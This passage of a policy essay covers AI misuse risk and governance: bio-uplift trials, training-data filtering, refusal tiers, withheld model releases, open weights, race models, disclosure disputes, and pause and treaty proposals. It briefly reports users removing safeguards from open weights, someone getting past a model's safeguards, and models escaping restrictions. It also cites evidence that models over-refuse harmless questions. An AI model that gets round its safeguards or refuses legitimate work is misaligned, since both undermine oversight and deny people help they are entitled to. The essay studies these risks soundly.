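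That range leaves little room for a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect that studies should be able to detect. But small gains could multiply. If a project had five independent steps and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, the whole project would be more than five times as likely to succeed. The trial found no sign of gains multiplying across its three core tasks. Steps are also seldom independent, because the same person's skill affects all of them.

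Some people took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tests this explanation against participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing materials, which people could do at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 29 went on to use a combination of materials and a method that could work. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the apparent 21 percent. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

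The trial is therefore a poor guide to what people could do with the models of late 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, calling inexperience a weak security strategy because they think the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. "Myth" seems too strong, since 59 percent of the people who had workable materials still failed at a simplified task in a fully equipped laboratory.

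People who already have some expertise may also be a greater worry than novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields. In the earlier example of 1,060 groups that might misuse a published finding, one of the 1,000 unskilled groups and ten of the 50 moderately skilled ones could apply it. If AI tripled the number of capable groups at both skill levels, it would add two unskilled groups and 20 moderately skilled ones.

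### Why there are so few trials

A realistic study of whether AI helps people make weapons could break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that need similar skills, but the results don't always predict performance on actual weapons work. Bengio and colleagues add that publishing the results can itself create an information hazard, so some evaluators give few details or withhold their findings. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. Outsiders therefore have to trust a company's statement that its model is safe, or that it is dangerous enough to restrict.

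The trials are also slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos, warns that such work can take months to plan and run. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to an account by one of its researchers published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies launched four leading models while the trial was running. The researcher thinks the main shortage is of skilled staff, and proposes a large trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Trials with teams of experts would be even harder to run.

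Companies have had to act before the evidence was clear. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can restrict what a model reveals in several ways, which differ in how well they survive the release of the weights.

| Method | When it acts | Once anyone can download the weights |
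|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Before the model learns | Still helps, unless someone teaches the model what it missed |
| Refusals and classifiers | When someone asks a question | Users can remove them |
| Vetting users | Before someone gets access | No longer possible |
| Withholding the weights | At release | Too late |

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training models from scratch without text related to biological threats. A program flagged about 8 percent of the documents because they contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed them all. In another version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

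They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with protections added afterwards. A filtered model has to learn the material almost from the beginning, while one that was trained to hide it can recover it quickly.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous facts that someone supplies, for instance through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information could read it without the model. Their reply is less reassuring if the model helps people mainly by explaining the information. They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but it didn't help, and some models scored better on the hazardous questions afterwards.

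Their models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, or whether a model could develop dangerous abilities from data that a filter had judged harmless. If a model could infer the missing facts, the filter would have to remove much more than those facts.

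Filtering has other drawbacks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that removing whole documents discards useful text along with the harmful, and that a model that has seen little of a subject can be harder to train to refuse questions about it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that developers could get stronger protection by actively suppressing a subject during training. They tested this on a model with one billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Teaching the model medicine afterwards took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Such a strong method makes it more important to choose the subject narrowly, because a model that has trouble learning medicine, for example, would be less useful to doctors.

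### Deciding which questions to refuse

A company can also train a model to refuse dangerous questions, and run classifiers that check what people ask and what the model answers. The hard part is deciding which questions and answers are too dangerous to allow. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for biology, with 542 questions that 15 specialists wrote by hand.

The questions fall into three tiers. The highest has 249 questions about a very small body of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these for nearly everyone, and developers should leave the material out of the training data. The second tier has 149 questions about dual-use research that verified scientists may need. The third has 144 questions that are harmless or touch on risky subjects only in general or well-known terms, and models should always answer them. A model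 that refused everything would pass the first two tiers but fail the third completely. Excessive refusal is a real danger, because an earlier comparison of 32 models found that those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Even a well-drawn line protects people only if several companies observe it, since a user can try another model if one refuses. As with the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious developer may decide what becomes available. Marshall and colleagues hope that developers will adopt a common minimum standard.

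Safeguards sometimes fail, so companies also watch how people use their models. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying cases of biological research with Claude that Anthropic found and blocked. Gounder points out that the company did this voluntarily. It could do so only because the users were running Claude on Anthropic's computers.

### Withheld release, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

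In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for misleading news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The fears look excessive now, but the delay did little harm, and it gave developers practice in withholding a model before the stakes were high.

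A company that gives the wrong person access to a model can correct the mistake only if it has kept the weights to itself. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own computers, so it could cut off anyone who misused it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other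 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. The roughly 50 initial partners had therefore found an average of about 200 flaws each. A team that repaired 20 a month would need ten months to fix 200, though the largest companies have many teams.

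The American government was slow to decide how its own agencies should use the model. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction on how to get access. Two days later, the export-control letter took the next versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. On 26 June, officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and a new OpenAI model also had a limited release (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

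Anthropic has since settled on two versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that Mythos 5.1 remained limited to a small set of vetted organisations, while the public could use Fable 5.1. In November the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

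This arrangement lets most people benefit from a powerful model without giving them all its abilities. But Fable's safeguards now have to hold, because the underlying model still has the dangerous abilities. A report that someone had got past the safeguards prompted the June order. The company also has to judge who should get the less restricted version. A large bank can probably prove its good intentions more easily than a volunteer who maintains an important program alone.

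### The dispute over open weights

Withholding a model gains time only until somebody releases the weights of an equally capable one. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. In December Sebastian Raschka calculated from general test scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Developers can narrow the gap by training on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. If the cybersecurity estimate also applies to Mythos Preview, the head start its partners received in April ended in October or November, before a team that needed ten months for repairs could have finished.

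Supporters say open weights make AI more transparent, help independent research and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Outsiders can study a model closely and repair its faults. A hospital or small software project that would never get onto a company's list can download a model and keep using it, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight. If only a few companies have the best models, those companies and their governments decide who can defend themselves. Open weights reduce that power but don't spread it evenly, because the largest models need expensive computers to run.

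Opponents reply that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Attackers can remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, where no company can see what they do. The researcher writing for METR thinks a company can sometimes tolerate a few months of uncertainty about a closed model, because it can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. That reasoning fails for open weights, so developers need good evidence before release, and the best evidence takes the longest to collect.

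In biology, many specialised tools are already open. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another study, 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those (about one in seven of all the top tools) were fully open source. Restrictions on chatbots do not stop experts from using these tools directly, though a novice might still need a chatbot's help.

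Much of the disagreement is about how quickly defenders can use a model. In software, a model that finds a flaw can often help write the repair, so wide access may do more good than harm if people install the repairs promptly. A model might also help design a vaccine in days, but that would remove only one of the delays that make biological defences slow. The argument that openness helps defenders is therefore much stronger for software than for the small part of biology that could help start a pandemic.

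Filtering offers a compromise, because developers could leave out that small part and still release the weights. Most users would lose very little. But an attacker can choose which model to download, so one capable open-weight model without the filter would undo much of the benefit of filtering the others.

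## What rival developers should know about each other

A company that withholds a dangerous model has a head start only until a rival catches up, and how carefully it uses that time depends partly on how close it thinks the rival is. A simple model of a race suggests that companies can become more reckless when they can all see where the others stand.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

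A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the gaps in skill are usually too wide for a team to close by dropping its precautions.

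Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and µ is 2. Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the other will do.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by five percentage points. But it would also add a 10 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, roughly cancelling the gain. Both teams therefore take every precaution and avoid disaster.

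If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. Weak teams know they will probably lose unless they reduce safety, and stronger teams have to allow for this. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and the winner is the team with the higher score, measured as capability minus safety. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25 percent chance of disaster.

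If both capabilities are public, the weaker team will give up all its precautions to win, because it gets nothing from its rival's success. The stronger team has to keep its score at 1.2 to stay ahead, so its safety level is only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is now 70 percent.

Public knowledge can also help. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the stronger team would know that it could take every precaution and still stay ahead, so there would be no risk. If the stronger team knew only its own capability, it would still choose a precaution level of 0.75.

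With n teams, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en) when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1). When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by e. No safety level can exceed 1. The table uses the resulting formulas to average the risk over all possible capabilities.

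| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest, and Armstrong and colleagues call this an example of an information hazard. The choice between private and public knowledge is less clear, because public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little, as the third row shows.

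"Racing to the Precipice" described total ignorance, in which developers know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', as close to the truth in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That is a poor description of companies that now measure their progress continually. For them, the practical question is whether to share what they already know about themselves.

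### When openness is safer

In this race the higher score always wins, however small the lead, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how reliably the leader wins. When decisiveness is zero, the winner is random. When it is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

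In one model of competition between rival developers, decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a developer win. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the main example. Below that, the benefit of discovering a wide gap between rivals outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues use fit their model only loosely. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. The Americans built faster instead. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information, in which a country that believed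 it was behind took more risks. But the Americans were acting on a false belief, which is a different problem from not knowing their rival's strength.

Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Knowing that a rival is far behind doesn't always end a race, though. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb program, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

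A team that is far behind does not always give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so evidence that a rival is being careful might encourage care in return. Whether a trailing team takes risks may depend on how hostile the rivals are. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a wider gap raises the risk between bitter rivals and lowers it between milder ones.

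Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology improves on an existing one and developers know how effort turns into results. Much of AI development in 2026 fits that description, which suggests caution about publishing developers' exact positions in the race. But nobody has measured decisiveness or enmity for these companies, so the models can't show whether a particular disclosure is safe.

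### What there is to be open about

In all these models, information means knowing how capable a rival is, and having it doesn't make anyone more capable. But much of what a developer could share would make its rivals more capable, so it helps to separate the kinds of openness, as Bostrom did in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

| What developers share | Short-term effect | Long-term effect |
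|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | More people use and improve existing methods | Rivals draw level, so the leader can't afford to slow down |
| Safety methods | Others can adopt them and look for faults | Whoever wins is more likely to have good precautions |
| Goals | Outsiders can object, or decide whom to support | Rivals with acceptable goals have less to fear from each other |
| Capability | Governments and the public can prepare | Uncertain: it could help rivals cooperate or make them race harder |

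Bostrom thinks the short-term effects of sharing research are mostly good. His main long-term worry is that some safety work may be possible only when a powerful system is nearly finished. A developer whose rivals have read all its research may not have enough of a lead to stop and do that work without losing the race.

In the two-team example, if a leak raised the weaker team's capability from 0.3 to 1.2 and both teams knew it, the leader's safety level would fall from 1 to 0.3, even though neither team had become more hostile or less responsible.

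The balance also depends on whose interests count. Openness about science and code probably brings powerful AI sooner, which might matter a great deal to people who are old or ill now. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would mind a few years' delay much less than a small increase in the risk of disaster. Openness about safety methods and goals looks good on either view. Openness about methods and capability is harder to judge, and two companies handled it differently in November 2026.

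### The METR redactions

METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw data on training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

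METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Readers could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could give its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe the important evidence it had to leave out. The public evidence was mainly a benchmark index, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before. With all developers' models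 included, the figure was 1.4.

Anthropic therefore revealed roughly how fast it was progressing, but not its methods. Rivals learned that they might be falling behind, and such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. They didn't get the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz says was redacted and could have helped them decide where to direct their own research. Bostrom's argument about narrow leads supports this choice. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's profits, and an outsider can't tell which passages the company would have removed for safety alone.

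An earlier omission is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Knowing about this uncertainty would not have helped a rival build anything, but readers needed to know about it to judge how close the company was to its own warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed that threshold already.

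Legislators have not seen the evidence either. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full METR report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the refusal letter, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing the material does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

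Byrne is right that these are separate questions, but every additional copy gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March. In May, attackers had also tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and has since spent more on security. A committee could reduce the danger by reading the report on Anthropic's premises and not keeping a copy.

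### OpenAI's published record

On 22 November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what comes next. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepted that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

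Outsiders could use the data immediately. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

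The measure is narrow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress in that time came from later stages of training. Models also divide text into pieces differently, which makes it hard to compare companies. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that the sample is small.

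OpenAI's figures were more useful to the public than Anthropic's redacted evidence in one respect, because anyone could analyse the figures and disagree. METR's assessment was far broader, but readers had to trust people who had seen material that readers could not. METR gave regulators a warning they could act on, and OpenAI gave them a measure that might one day form part of a common standard. Regulators can't yet use that measure to compare companies, since nobody else has the test sample, but they could ask each company for its own record over time.

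Competitors learned from OpenAI that large improvements in pretraining were still possible, but not how to make them. This probably helped them less than the British hint helped the French hydrogen bomb designers, because the leading companies have their own records of pretraining loss and could already test OpenAI's released models. A company that had given up on pretraining would have learned the most.

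### How a lead leaks away

Secrecy about methods does less good when researchers change jobs, because they take the methods with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where both companies are based, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. A departing researcher can't legally take files or reveal trade secrets, but will remember which approaches failed. A few people can carry a lot of this tacit knowledge, which E. O. Lawrence's students once took to other cyclotron laboratories.

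Product announcements give hints too. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and that more of it improved results, but kept the details secret. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests, and described how it had trained the model. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but OpenAI had shown that it was worth pursuing.

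Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, requires neither a rival's staff nor hints about its methods. In 2023 a Stanford group used it to make a small model called Alpaca for less than $600, with 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Researchers at Berkeley soon found that such imitations copied style better than knowledge. Distillation works better when the answers include the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, to make much smaller models good at mathematics.

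A company can make its model harder to copy by hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1 partly for competitive reasons, and by blocking customers who seem to be collecting answers in bulk. But a rival can spread its questions over many accounts, and answers good enough for ordinary customers are also worth copying. The surest defence is not to release the model, but that also leaves the public knowing less. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress had not sped up much since the release of Mythos, and that the acceleration was clear only when internal models were included.

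Some people hope that a responsible developer will get far enough ahead to slow down when the danger is greatest. A developer with a six-month lead could stop for three months and still be ahead, but not if leaks have cut its real lead to two months. Faster research might widen the lead, but a rival that distils or steals a model that can do research may speed up too.

Trying to build a lead can also provoke competition that erodes it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the gains from racing may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. *The IAEA Solution* describes a different use for a lead, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard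 that agrees not to pursue the dangerous one. The leader can make that offer only while it has discoveries the laggard wants.

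## Agreements to hold back

A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so many people have proposed ways for rivals to be careful together. The proposals range from the mildest, in which funders would favour safer technologies, to the strongest, which would let states attack one another's computers.

| Proposal | Who acts | What triggers it | How others check | What a defector gains |
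|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | Funders and governments | A forecast of danger | Hardly at all | The dangerous technology, sooner |
| Company commitments | Each developer | Its own tests and judgement | Mostly company reports | Speed and sales |
| Joint pause | All the leading developers | Not yet agreed | Systems that don't yet exist | Possibly the lead |
| Treaty | Governments | The treaty takes effect | Chip tracking, inspections, spying | Possibly the lead, at the risk of sanctions or worse |
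| Deterrence through sabotage | Rival states | Signs that one state may soon dominate | Spying | Dominance, if it can hide or protect its project |

### Choosing what to develop first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that people could permanently stop a dangerous technology, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous technique is due in ten years and the defence against it in 14. If funders speed up the defence by two years and delay the technique by two, both will arrive in 12 years, with no gap between them.

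Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022. They distinguish safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, from defensive ones, which protect people from its effects. The weakened bacteria that biologists chose at Asilomar were a safety technology, and an air filter that stops germs is a defensive one. Funders can also support substitutes that offer similar benefits with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal.

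Developing defensive technology doesn't require an agreement. One funder can pay for better air filters, and they will work whether or not anyone else slows work on dangerous technology. But this approach does little to stop a developer who wants the dangerous technology and has the money to build it.

It is also hard to tell in advance which work is protective. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, which they hoped would make AI safer. The method helped models follow instructions, but it also helped turn them into popular products such as ChatGPT, which intensified competition. Bostrom's 2002 list shows the same difficulty. He wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to arrive early because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology, though he acknowledged that it had dangers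 of its own. Some recent treaty proposals would ban superintelligence.

Sandbrink and colleagues reply that forecasts are sometimes good enough, and that funders can still do some good after a harmful technology has begun to spread. This reply seems right for clear cases such as faster outbreak detection, but it is less helpful for a program that finds software flaws, because such a program benefits whoever runs it first.

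### What companies have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

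OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, though rivals keep much of the evidence secret. A company that considers itself the most responsible developer may never find a project it should join. If every company made this promise and each thought itself the safest, nobody would stop.

Safety frameworks depend less on comparisons with rivals. A company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The company usually runs the tests and interprets the results, so it can decide that a model falls just short of a threshold. Some frameworks also let the company relax its requirements. OpenAI's 2025 version allows this if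 a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change publicly and meets certain other conditions. This protects OpenAI from being the only company to hold back, but one careless developer could lower standards elsewhere.

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to disclose what their models can do and to have a way of shutting them down, even during training. They will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

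The published versions of the Paris call on AI differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and says the declaration remains open to others. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian text leaves it out.

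The signatories also want to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and other early signs of harm. So far they have agreed only to explore whether this needs a new mechanism. Sharing an alert takes a company little effort and could help its rivals avoid the same accident. But a company that stays silent avoids embarrassment, and outsiders may never learn what happened.

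An alert can be an information hazard, since a full account of how a model escaped its restrictions could help someone repeat the escape. Companies could send the details to other developers first and publish them later, as researchers do with software flaws. The Call also provides for a public collection of "non-sensitive" evaluation findings, which could include the procedures testers use to attack models. The Call doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive.

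### A pause that rivals can check

Anthropic raised the possibility of a joint pause in June 2026. Its *When AI builds itself* says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development of the most advanced AI. The company expects that it would take part in a pause if systems existed to verify it and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging a global pause, but Anthropic's own text is more conditional.

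The company worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. It said this had not happened yet, but by May its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own software. It thought people might lose control of systems that built their successors, because small faults could grow from one generation to the next.

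According to Anthropic, a pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic proposed no answers to these questions, but said it would research verification and organise discussions. It thought one company could pause immediately alone, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead.

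A company could gain a lot by cheating. Anthropic writes that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever continued in secret might inherit the lead. Suppose a company gains nothing by keeping the agreement, gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 5 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors must then catch more than two thirds of cheats for cheating to lose on average. If undetected cheating gains 100, they must catch more than 95 percent. They must also catch cheats before the work is finished, because a penalty may mean little to a company that has already built what it wanted.

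Anthropic slowed some of its work on its own. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed its "temporary pace changes" but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a more definite rule, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Independent evaluators would work inside the company, and the government might be able to block training or releases.

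This rule has a clear start and a fixed end. Outsiders can't easily see how a company uses an unreleased model, but evaluators who work there might. If only American companies followed the rule, though, they could lose much of their lead. In December 2026 the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best public closed models, a gap roughly as long as Amodei's longest pause.

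Competition law may also be an obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A government could remove the legal doubt by ordering the pause itself. The Council on Foreign Relations is sceptical of Anthropic's idea for a different reason, describing it as an extremely complex process of arms control.

### A treaty to limit computing and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that shows what such arms control might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it remained too dangerous, potentially for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*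 (2023), also proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

The United States and China would lead the 2025 version. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

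The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would forbid any new training run of more than 10^24 operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 to train, so nobody could train a model on that scale again. People could keep using existing models.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities it had declared to inspectors. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they could complete 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore run modest experiments without permission, but training a forbidden model would be impractical.

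Limits on chips alone would weaken over time because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^24 operations to reach today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could reach it in a week.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until 10^22 operations do the work of 10^24 |
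|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years |
| 1.1 times | 48 years |

The original limits would stay meaningful for 30 years only if the treaty held progress below about 17 percent a year. The treaty's governing bodies could lower the limits as methods improved, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

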